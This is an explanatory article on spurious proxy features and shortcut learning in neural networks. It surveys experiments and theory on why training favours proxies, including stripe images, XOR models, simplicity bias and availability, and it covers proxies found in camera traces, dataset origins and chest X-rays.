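# Spurious proxy features in neural networks and their brittleness under small parameter changes

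## What a spurious proxy feature is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training on examples. If the examples are photographs labelled as cows or camels, any property that tracks the labels helps the network sort them, even one unrelated to the animals, such as the colour of the ground or the total brightness of the picture. A spurious proxy feature, or proxy for short, predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. A core feature determines the label and continues to predict it when conditions change. Many researchers suspect that proxies make networks fragile, so that a slight change to the input or the network itself makes the answer wrong.

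### The stripe experiment

In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) built an example simple enough to check by arithmetic. They drew 32 by 32 pixel greyscale images, each with a light stripe three pixels wide on a dark background. The label was the stripe's direction, horizontal or vertical, which is all a person would look at. But they also made every pixel 0.01 brighter in vertical images and 0.01 darker in horizontal ones, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a difference the eye does not normally pick up.

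A stripe covers 96 pixels, so without the offset the pixel values of any image add up to 96. The offset changes that total by 1,024 × 0.01, or 10.24, raising it to 106.24 for vertical images and lowering it to 85.76 for horizontal ones. A classifier can therefore sort the images perfectly by checking whether the total is above 96, without reference to any stripe.

The training set held 60 images, one for each possible position of the stripe in each direction. The network was a small convolutional network, a standard design for images that slides small filters across the picture. It scored 100% on 1,000 test images with offsets between 0.009 and 0.010. It scored 0% on 1,000 images with the shading swapped, so that the horizontal ones were slightly too bright, even though the swap changes no pixel's value by more than 0.02. Classifying by the stripe's direction would have scored 100% on both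 sets, and random guessing about 50%.

It is less clear whether the network used exactly the pixel total. That rule would give 100% and 0% at any offset, but at offsets between 0.006 and 0.007 the network scored 98.5% and 0.6%. Thesing and colleagues conclude that the learnt rule is probably close to the total but not identical to it. Training consisted of ten passes over a single batch of 60 images, so the network was adjusted only ten times. They report that they ran the code a few times to get a network with exactly 0%, and that they did not study how often training ends in such a rule, so the experiment shows only that it can.

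Another experiment by Thesing and colleagues compares how much data a network needs to learn each rule. Each input is a pair of numbers. The first runs from about 0.74 to 1 and falls into one of seven bands whose labels alternate; the second is 0.0001 for one label and 0 for the other. When the second number was present, the network learned to use it as a proxy from only seven training points, and still did so with 5,000. When the second number was always 0, the network learned neither rule from 5,000 points, but learned the bands from 10,000. Thesing and colleagues proved that the network was large enough to represent the bands, so capacity was not the obstacle.

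### The false-structure conjecture

Thesing and colleagues call such a rule a false structure, which they define as one that agrees with the intended rule on every example in some set but disagrees with it somewhere outside that set. They conjecture that current training forces networks into false structures. They also conjecture that a false structure is simpler than the intended one, so training finds it with less data, and that it is unstable, so tiny changes to the input break it. A further part of the conjecture is that the false structure correlates well with the true one, but this is nearly part of the definition. The definition does not require simplicity or instability, and later sections test these two claims separately.

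They concede that the conjecture can't be proved in the usual mathematical way, because real training only approximates the best network, and they compare it to a postulate in physics. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) does prove a theorem that partly covers it. For any perturbation size, however small, the paper constructs classification problems on which every accurate network of a fixed size fails after a change smaller than that to at most two input coordinates. A stable and accurate network exists for the same data, but it has different dimensions. The proof shows that the accurate network of fixed size learns an unstable feature that correlates with the label, as conjectured. However, the theorem requires far more data relative to the network's size than is usual in practice. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units, it requires around a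 billion points, times a constant, and this number multiplies with every further layer.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used an earlier version of the stripe images and gives a different explanation, that the classifiers are too inflexible for the task. A linear classifier only adds up weighted pixels, so it cannot represent the direction of a line, and brightness is the best feature it can use. This explains why linear classifiers rely on brightness, but not why the convolutional network in the 2019 experiment did, since a convolutional network can represent direction.

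### How a network arrives at a rule

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each label. A loss function compares the scores with the correct labels and returns a number that is large when the network is wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step, often many thousands of times.

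Training provides information about the task only through the labels. If direction and brightness both bring the loss close to zero, the loss does not indicate which is the better rule. Other factors, including a bias toward simple features, then determine which one the network learns.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network could follow into nested sets. Only some rules fit the training data. Some of those also do well on new data from the same source, and the rest have overfitted. Among the rules that pass this test, the intended one also works on data from a different source, while shortcuts fail there. A shortcut is therefore a decision rule built on a proxy. The paper gives the example of a network that separates pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom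 left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind but could only guess once the objects could appear anywhere, because it had learnt their locations. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the label equally well in the original pictures, so no test on pictures of that kind could have shown which rule the network used.

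### Core part and spurious part

To reason about this in general, theorists split the input in two. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, write each input as a combination of an invariant part, here called the core part, and a spurious part. For a photograph these might be the shape of the animal and the background. The usual condition concerns how each part relates to the label y:

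- P(y | core part) is the same in training and in test.
- P(y | spurious part) may differ between the two.

In the simplest version of the cow and camel problem, the label is +1 or −1 and the core part equals the label. The spurious part, which represents the background, is a number that has the same sign as the label with probability p during training. At test time that probability can be anything. If p is 0.95, a rule that reads only the spurious part is right 95% of the time in training, but it is always wrong if every test cow is in a desert and every test camel is in a meadow.

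The split between core and spurious features depends partly on how the task is defined. Nagarajan and colleagues define the invariant part as whatever the best classifier relies on, where "best" means the smallest worst-case error over a given family of test conditions, so the core part can change when the family does. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 of them, about 4%, used the definition from statistics, on which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Far more papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (44%) or is irrelevant to the task (36%). They also give a case where the statistical definition misleads. Tides and moonlight vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon, so the link between them is not causal, yet it is stable and would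 predict tides quite well. A model that used it would rely on a spurious correlation in the statistical sense but would have no proxy problem in the sense that matters here. Under the practical definition, a correlation is spurious only relative to a particular task and particular changes of conditions.

### Three ideas that often merge

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some researchers mean a feature that fails when conditions shift, others mean one that is not causal, and others mean one that a tiny adversarial change can reverse. Because these descriptions often fit the same feature, people come to treat them as one. When studying fragility, it helps to distinguish proxies that people can see, proxies that they cannot, and non-robust features.

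A grassy background is easy to see, so anyone who suspects that a network uses it as a proxy for cows can test the network on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The changes that cause errors depend on exactly which proxy the network uses. Thesing and colleagues imagine a training set in which every picture of a fire truck also contains a small horizontal blue line. A network that has learned to detect a horizontal blue line will fail if the line is tilted or turned green, but neither change affects a network that has learned to detect any line.

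People cannot see a proxy such as a pixel total, and often cannot name it. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks also use high-frequency image patterns, which are almost invisible to the eye, as proxies. Testers cannot deliberately collect counterexamples to a cue they haven't noticed, so proxies like these can go undetected even in careful testing.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on natural data, but a very small, chosen change to the input can reverse it. The definition concerns only the size of that change, not whether the feature is visible or whether it fails when conditions shift. The pixel total of the stripe images is a vivid but slightly misleading example, because it happens to be invisible, spurious and non-robust all at once. Grass is spurious, but replacing it with sand changes half the picture. The count of white pixels in the star and moon pictures is also a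 pixel statistic, but reversing it requires visibly enlarging the moon. A non-robust feature may also keep predicting the label in every natural photograph, in which case an ordinary change of conditions does not make it fail. Showing that a network relies on a proxy therefore does not show that small changes will break it.

### Why ordinary test accuracy hides a shortcut

The counts in this table are invented. Two networks classify the same 1,000 test photographs, one relying mostly on the background and the other on the animal's shape.

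| Group | Photographs | Correct, using background | Correct, using shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 456 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 5 | 24 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 456 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 5 | 24 |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 960 (96%) |
| Worst group | | 20% | 96% |

Average accuracy weights each group by its size, and the groups where proxy and label disagree are small, so failures on them barely lower the average. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where a network does worst, and it clearly distinguishes the two networks.

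Real networks show gaps of this kind. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed groups by crossing each label with each value of a suspected proxy. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a standard image network had an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On celebrity faces, where the label was hair colour and the proxy was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On pairs of sentences, where words such as "never" were the proxy for contradiction, they were 82.5% and 65.7%. These gaps did not appear in training, where accuracy was at least 99.9% even on the worst groups. When they stopped the Waterbirds training early, average accuracy fell to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%.

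Worst-group accuracy, the most common measure in this field, can be computed only after someone has named the proxy and labeled the groups, so it cannot detect a proxy that nobody has noticed. The groups that matter are also small. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. A network may do badly on such a group partly because it had few examples to learn from, so a low score suggests that the network relies on the proxy but does not measure how much.

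### What counts as a small change

An input perturbation changes the data given to a fixed network, so the network computes f(x + r) instead of f(x). A weight perturbation changes the network's weights, which affects its output for every input. "Small" needs a separate definition for each kind of perturbation.

Common measures of the size of an input change include the largest change to any single pixel, the number of pixels changed, and the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). If a classifier of the stripe images used exactly the pixel total, darkening every pixel of a vertical image by slightly more than 0.01 would change its classification. Fawzi and colleagues give the length of the smallest such change as √d × a, for d pixels and an offset of a, which here comes to 0.32. Turning eleven white pixels black would also work, and this change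 is small by the number of pixels changed but large by the largest change to a single pixel. Changing the stripe from vertical to horizontal alters 174 pixels by about 1 each, a length of about 13.

The size of change a classifier can tolerate also depends on whether the change is random or deliberately chosen. Fawzi and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can tolerate random noise larger than the smallest harmful change by a factor that grows as √d, where d is the number of inputs. For an image with 1,024 pixels, that factor is about 32. Independent errors mostly cancel when the classifier sums its inputs, while a chosen change can make every pixel shift the sum in the same direction.

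The absolute size of a change to a network's weights reveals little on its own. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the outputs unchanged. After this rescaling, changing a weight by 0.01 has a tenth of the effect it had before in the first layer and ten times the effect in the second. The size of the change relative to the weights, together with the number of weights that change, is therefore usually more informative.

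Two routine engineering operations are at opposite ends of that count. Quantisation stores weights, or activations, with fewer bits, rounding each one to the nearest available level. It changes nearly every weight, by at most about 0.2% of the covered range with 8 bits and about 3% with 4 bits if the levels are evenly spaced. Pruning sets some weights to zero, which changes each of them by its full size and leaves the rest unchanged. Engineers often remove the smallest weights first to keep the total change low.

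The pixel-total rule illustrates these sizes. As a network, it has 1,024 weights, all equal to 1, and a fixed threshold of 96. The total for a vertical image is about 10 above the threshold. Random errors of 10% in every weight typically change that total by about 1, so the network still classifies the image correctly. Reducing every weight by 10% lowers the total by 10.6, which makes the network classify every vertical image as horizontal.

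## Why training favours proxies

The loss does not determine which of two predictive features a network will use, so much depends on which it learns first. Once the first feature has reduced the loss, little error remains for the second to correct. A small network trained on artificial data shows why one feature is learned before the other.

### A proxy against XOR

Let each input be a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label y is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This rule is called XOR ("exclusive or") and can be written as y = −x₁x₂. The third number, x₃, is the proxy, and it equals the label with probability p. The remaining numbers are random noise. Neither x₁ nor x₂ helps predict the label on its own, but x₃ alone predicts it correctly a fraction p of the time.

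The network has two layers. A neuron in the first layer is active when its weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by one further weight, a, and averages the results. All the weights start out small and random, so every score is at first close to zero and every example has the same influence on the gradient. The first step of gradient descent then changes a neuron's weight on the input xᵢ in proportion to

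a × (average of y·xᵢ over the data, counting inactive cases as zero).

For the proxy, y·x₃ is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the neuron is active about half the time, so the average is about p − ½. For x₁, the product y·x₁ equals −x₂, which averages to zero over all inputs but not quite to zero over those that activate the neuron. This is because a neuron with a positive weight on x₂ is active slightly more often when x₂ is +1. The resulting average has a size of about 0.4 times the ratio of the weight on x₂ to the length of the neuron's whole weight vector. With d inputs and random starting weights, that ratio is typically 1/√d. With 100 inputs and a proxy that is right 90% of the time, the push is 0.4 on the proxy's weight and about 0.04 on the weight for x₁.

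The XOR signal also grows, because a neuron's weights on x₁ and x₂ reinforce each other. Their useful combination increases exponentially at a rate comparable to the proxy's, but its initial push is weaker than the proxy's by a factor of about √d.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, turned this into a theorem about a complete training run. They train both layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a batch of examples, and they use new examples for every batch. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the proxy comes to match the sign of its second-layer weight a. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the proxy weight grows exponentially until the network's answer on almost any input is x₃. All this takes up only a small part of the run, and whether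 XOR can catch up with the proxy depends on the rest.

A network cannot learn XOR if the proxy is reliable enough. Each example influences the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Once the network is confident, this probability is about e^(−γ) for examples where the proxy is right, with γ being the size of the network's score. Most examples then have little effect on any weight, including the weights needed for XOR. Examples where the proxy is wrong keep their influence, but they are few. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that their share shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input dimension d grows. Under this assumption, accuracy tends to 100% where proxy and label agree and to 0% where they disagree, even after roughly as many examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a proxy.

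Only the last phase of the proof needs that assumption. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the proxy's weight stops growing once the network's confidence matches p, and the exceptions keep pushing the network towards XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, when exceptions were common enough, several neurons learnt XOR around step 500 and the rest used the proxy. A simplified calculation for a single neuron gives the XOR signal a growth rate of 2p(1 − p) × log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.40 for a proxy that is right 90% of the time, 0.09 at 99% and 0.014 at 99.9%. This suggests that a reliable proxy greatly delays the learning of XOR but doesn't prevent it, though nobody has yet proved this for the whole network. The theorem is also limited to very large d, two-layer networks and one particular pair of features.

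### Varying the proxy

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already varied both the reliability and the complexity of the proxy. Many of their features are parities, which are products of a fixed set of ±1 inputs. XOR is a two-input parity with its sign reversed. They calculate that each input added to a parity weakens its initial gradient by a factor of roughly √n, where n is the total number of inputs. This agrees with the gap between XOR and a single input.

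Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on fresh data and measured how long each took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. Simpler proxies generally caused longer delays, but even a proxy almost as complex as the core feature caused one. The proxy's reliability had little effect on the delay until it passed a threshold, after which the delay grew steeply. Even with a proxy that was right 99% of the time, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. A calculation in the same work suggests why high reliability causes such long delays. Once part of the network has made the best possible use of a proxy that is right with probability p, the gradient towards the core feature falls to 4p(1 − p) of what it would otherwise be, which is 36% when the proxy is right 90% of the time and 4% when it is right 99% of the time.

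After the network learned the core feature, a reliable proxy stayed in its own group of neurons through much more training, even with a penalty on large weights. A proxy that was right about 60% of the time faded.

Networks do not always learn the proxy before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase functions, which they consider closer to real data than parities. These functions depend on a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where learning each term helps the network learn the next. Networks trained on them learnt parts of the proxy and parts of the core feature at the same time.

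### The simplicity-bias experiments of 2020

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions. Researchers had used it to explain why large networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that it also explains some of the networks' failures. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight cuts needed to separate the classes with it. In one dataset, each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to classify every example. The first coordinate needed one cut. Each of the other 49 needed four, because the two classes alternated in five bands along it.

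One experiment tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling the values of some of them among the test examples. Shuffling the first coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect on how well it separated the classes. The results were the same in a variant with 249 banded coordinates. A second experiment used images with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

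That result was probably too absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines the stacked pictures using a spectral analysis, which treats the top-ranked components as the most important features, and reports networks that do respond to the photographs. Either way, both halves of these pictures predict the label perfectly, so a network can ignore one half and still classify every training example correctly.

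In another of the 2020 experiments, Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate only 95% predictive and left the others, now with seven bands each, at 100%. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on test data, although networks trained without it reached 100%. On the training data, the networks that used the simple coordinate scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is more than that coordinate alone allows. They must have memorised most of the exceptions, and a memorised exception no longer pushes the network towards a better rule. A network cannot memorise exceptions when it sees fresh data at every step, as in the XOR and parity experiments, which may be partly why those networks eventually learned the core feature. Practical training usually repeats the same examples many times, and the Waterbirds networks described earlier also fitted nearly all their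 training exceptions.

### Predictivity and availability

The number of cuts does little to explain why a network relies on the background of a photograph when the bird is in plain view. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

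Their artificial data has two hidden features, each a number whose sign tends to match the label. The core feature's sign matches the label 90% of the time. Each feature is multiplied by an amplification factor and spread over 100 inputs in a random direction, so the experimenters can make one feature larger in the input without making it more informative. The statistically optimal classifier would also make some use of the less reliable feature, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier would.

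When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. At 64-fold amplification and 85% predictivity, this bias increased with network depth. Networks with only linear layers showed little bias, but a single non-linear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the contrast mathematically, using an approximation that treats a very wide network as a fixed function of pairs of inputs. In the linear case, the network is equally sensitive to the two features, whatever their amplification. In the non-linear case, the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation has more influence, so when two features are equally predictive, the more available one always has more influence. The derivation relies on several simplifications,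 and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size in a real network.

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square, with one feature encoded in each shape's colour. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, it also used the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting.

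### Feature strength in language models

In August 2026, researchers ran contests of this kind in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) to sort passages into two classes. In one contest, the first class held only code with Spanish text and the second only English prose. The researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, and found that it had learnt to sort by language. They tested 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, each in both combinations. For this pair, the other combination was English code against Spanish prose.

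They found that one number per feature, its strength, predicts most of the outcomes. As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the model follows one feature over the other. For pairs not used to fit the strengths, this method correctly predicted which feature would win 92.4% of the time. The strongest features included language and "leetspeak" (spelling with digits in place of letters), which are present throughout a passage. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

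The researchers compared fine-tuning with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. For probes, a feature's strength was close to the distance by which it shifts the average activation, much like amplification in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The match was looser for fine-tuning. For instance, a single random string planted in a passage was much stronger than expected from its effect on the activations.

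A feature's strength also depends partly on how it is paired with other features. The model learnt mood when it had to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but learnt confidence when it had to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. Counterexamples helped the weaker feature, and their effect depended on their number, whereas in the XOR analysis the outcome depends on their share of the data. AI agents did most of this work. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

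### Features that predict little or nothing

The features discussed so far all help predict the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks also learn features unrelated to the label. Suppose cow and camel pictures have equally bright backgrounds on average. Once a neuron is active mainly on cow pictures, it gets almost all its gradient from them, so training increases its weights on whatever they contain, including the bright background. In a linear network, the camel pictures would reduce the background weight by the same amount, but here they have little effect because the neuron is mostly inactive on them.

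This does harm when backgrounds change. If they darken, the neuron's total input falls, and the neuron may switch off and stop passing on the core feature. Zhang and colleagues proved that training a two-layer network can bring the error close to zero on data like the training data, while the error stays substantial after such a shift. They also proved that linear networks do not have this problem. The mechanism depends on background features whose average is not zero. The noise inputs in the XOR data do average to zero, and LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the weights on them stay small.

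It is less certain how much this matters in large networks. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to copy the internal representations of image models such as CLIP, which cope well with changed conditions. The copies did about as well as the originals on ordinary test data. On tests with changed conditions based on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they closed only about half the gap in robustness between standard networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that proxies cannot explain the remaining gap, because a copy should inherit its original's proxies. If so, contamination could be the cause, but their direct evidence from deep networks is mainly activation statistics and heat maps.

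Networks can also learn a feature that occurs too rarely to be of much use across the training data as a whole. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, out of 50,000 or 60,000 images in total. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With a pattern of random pixel values, three marked training images were enough for a clear increase in all six combinations of dataset and class that they report, and sometimes one was enough. Accuracy on unmarked images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

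The XOR proxy's head start cannot explain this effect, because three images in 60,000 contribute almost nothing to the average gradient. A more plausible explanation is that the network memorises individual examples. Availability also seems to matter, since patterns spread over the whole image generally had a stronger effect than small ones in a corner. Penalising large weights or adding random noise to the training images reduced the effect.

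### A shortcut relative to another feature

These cases fit poorly with the usual definitions of a shortcut, which rely on shifted conditions, causality or tiny adversarial changes. Li and colleagues instead define a shortcut by comparing two features in a given model. They take pairs of inputs that differ in feature A but agree in feature B, and measure how much more often the model gives them different labels than it should. They then repeat the measurement with A and B swapped. If the excess is larger for A, A is a shortcut relative to B.

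On this definition, a core feature can never be a shortcut. Li and colleagues also prove that any model that is right on some inputs and wrong on others has at least one shortcut relative to the core feature. This makes the definition very broad, since the model's own output counts as a feature and will generally meet the condition, whatever caused the errors. The definition is therefore more useful for comparing two features that someone has already named than for deciding whether a network has a proxy problem.

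Li and colleagues model training using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. Each training example is a player that can push the network towards the shortcut or the core feature, and its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. The network first learns the features that account for more of the variation in the data, which fits the findings on availability. In the long run, training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, whereas training on small batches favours the core feature. Experiments with coloured digits supported this. The XOR theorem, in which SGD learns the proxy, is compatible with the small-batch result because it requires batches much larger than the number of inputs. However, Li and colleagues assume that separate groups of neurons for the two features have already formed.

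### Whether simplicity is the cause

The claim that networks learn proxies because they are simpler fits parities well, since adding an input makes a parity more complex and weakens its first gradient. It fits other cases less well. A large circle is no simpler than a small square, and amplifying a feature doesn't change its complexity, yet size and amplification both affect what a network learns. The experiments support the broader claim that networks first learn the features that produce a strong gradient early in training, and keep relying on them as long as few training examples produce an opposing gradient. A feature's simplicity, size and repetition can each contribute to a strong gradient.

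Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also explain the preference for proxies by simplicity, but make it depend on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, which favours the rule with the smallest total of bits needed to describe it and bits needed to correct its predictions on N training examples. Suppose a core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a proxy but needs 0.1 fewer bits of correction per example. The proxy then has the smaller total up to 10,000 examples, after which the core feature does. If the proxy predicts every label perfectly, it needs no correction, so its total stays smaller however much data is added. This fits the number-pair experiment of Thesing and colleagues, where the proxy was perfect and more data did not stop the network from relying on it.

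The same reasoning allows for proxies that are more complex than the core feature. Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured digits that also carried watermarks from a large set of arbitrary patterns. The watermarks helped predict the label, but using them meant memorising the patterns. Their theory predicts that a network will use the digit's shape at moderate amounts of data, because of the bias towards simple rules, and turn to the watermarks only when there is enough data to make memorising them worthwhile. They report that trained networks followed this sequence.

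## Proxies found in images, medical scans and text

Researchers planted most of the proxies described so far. Networks also learn proxies that nobody planted, but these are harder to demonstrate. A probe can show that a network's activations contain certain information, but the network may not use that information to produce its answer. To show that the network uses a proxy, someone has to change the proxy without changing the content, or find errors that only the proxy would explain. According to a much-repeated story, an early network learnt to detect tanks by the weather in the photographs, but the details vary between tellings and nobody has traced the story to a documented experiment.

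### Camera and compression traces

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use to label or search pictures. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether the embeddings of 47 encoders reveal which camera took a picture and how software processed it. Many of the differences they studied are too subtle for people to see. For example, they tested JPEG compression by saving each picture at one of three fairly high quality levels, with one of two ways of storing colour.

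They then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the embedding. With encoders such as CLIP, which learn by matching pictures to captions, its accuracy could exceed 80% for compression (chance is 17%) and for sharpening and resizing (chance is 33%). To look for traces of the camera itself, they covered 95% of each picture so that the classifier could not infer the camera from the subject. It still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% by chance.

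To test whether such traces affect answers, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test picture by a vote among the reference pictures with the most similar embeddings. When the test picture had the same compression as only the correct class, or only the wrong classes, accuracy changed considerably in some encoders. It fell only slightly when all the reference pictures differed from the test picture in compression, or when compression varied at random. A trace skews the vote only if it is more common in some classes than in others, so a standard robustness test that changes every picture identically would miss most of the effect.

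They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The encoder had to find the matching photograph among many others. An encoder could be right almost every time when the wrong photographs came from a different type of camera than the query, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. The content of the photographs cannot explain the drop, because both cameras photographed the same things.

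Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the cause in the training data. In the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a picture's class is weakly associated with its JPEG settings, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they recompressed the training pictures to remove this association, a probe could barely recover the JPEG settings from the trained network, and did worse than with a network trained on the original pictures. Ordinary ImageNet training therefore causes networks to encode information about compression.

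When the researchers made the association strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same pattern as the training set, as expected with a shortcut. The network also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, which they had not manipulated, so it had apparently learnt to pick up fine pixel detail in general.

In captioned web pictures, topics are also associated with camera settings. For instance, pictures of football tend to be taken with longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million such pictures, and camera differences misled the networks most when topics and camera settings were most closely linked.

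In the 2026 tests, these traces still affected widely used encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels or captions, is among the least sensitive, probably because its training randomly blurs pictures and alters their colours. Adding the same alterations to ImageNet training made a standard network less sensitive and raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of that gain may have come simply from the network relying less on colour, which sketches usually lack.

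### The dataset a picture came from

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to identify whether a picture came from YFCC, CC or DataComp, three large image collections. YFCC consists of photographs from Flickr, and the other two contain captioned pictures from the wider web. A standard network had 84.7% accuracy, and one with only about 7,000 weights had 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

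Memorisation does not explain the result. When Liu and He split a single collection into three at random, networks could memorise which part each training picture belonged to, but did no better than chance on new pictures. Liu and He also doubted that compression or colour artefacts were the main cause, because accuracy stayed above 75% after they blurred the pictures, added noise or changed the colours.

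Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that resizing leaves another trace, which survives these changes. The collections differ in the original size of their pictures, and networks usually need every input to be the same size. Shrinking a large picture leaves different fine patterns from enlarging a small one. To test whether networks use these patterns, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures that showed no objects. Three networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the textures made at 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where pictures of about that size are most common. They assigned between 49% and 57% of the textures made at 640 by 640 pixels to CC, the most common source at that size.

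In another test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each picture, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%, slightly more than networks trained on the pictures themselves. The fine detail lost in resizing is therefore enough to identify the collection, but the textures are better evidence that networks trained on ordinary pictures use that detail.

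Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and argue that the collections hardly differ in content. When they grouped pictures by their DINOv2 embeddings, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. But this kind of grouping follows the largest differences between pictures, such as whether they show dogs or cars, and can miss a smaller difference that runs across all subjects. A linear classifier on the same embeddings identified the correct collection 67% of the time. Some volunteers in Liu and He's study also noticed that DataComp has many white backgrounds. The networks tested in 2026 clearly use traces of picture size, but they probably use content too.

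### Hospitals, scanners and knees

An image's source becomes a proxy when it correlates with the label. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often took chest X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* rebuilt models trained on such data and found that most of their performance came from shortcuts. Testing on X-rays from other sources may not reveal the problem, because the same shortcuts can be present there too.

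Other work supports the idea that chest X-rays contain usable signals unrelated to disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* cites earlier studies in which networks could tell X-rays from different hospitals apart. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and found that networks could rely on regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, with the strongest evidence in chest X-rays.

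More recent chest X-ray models seem to use one disease as a proxy for another. *RoentMod* edits an X-ray with no abnormal findings so that it shows one disease. Given these edited X-rays, existing models, including foundation models (large models trained on broad data as a basis for many tasks), also predicted higher probabilities of other diseases. The edits may have added signs of those diseases too, which could explain the result. The test does not show whether the models also use hospital signals.

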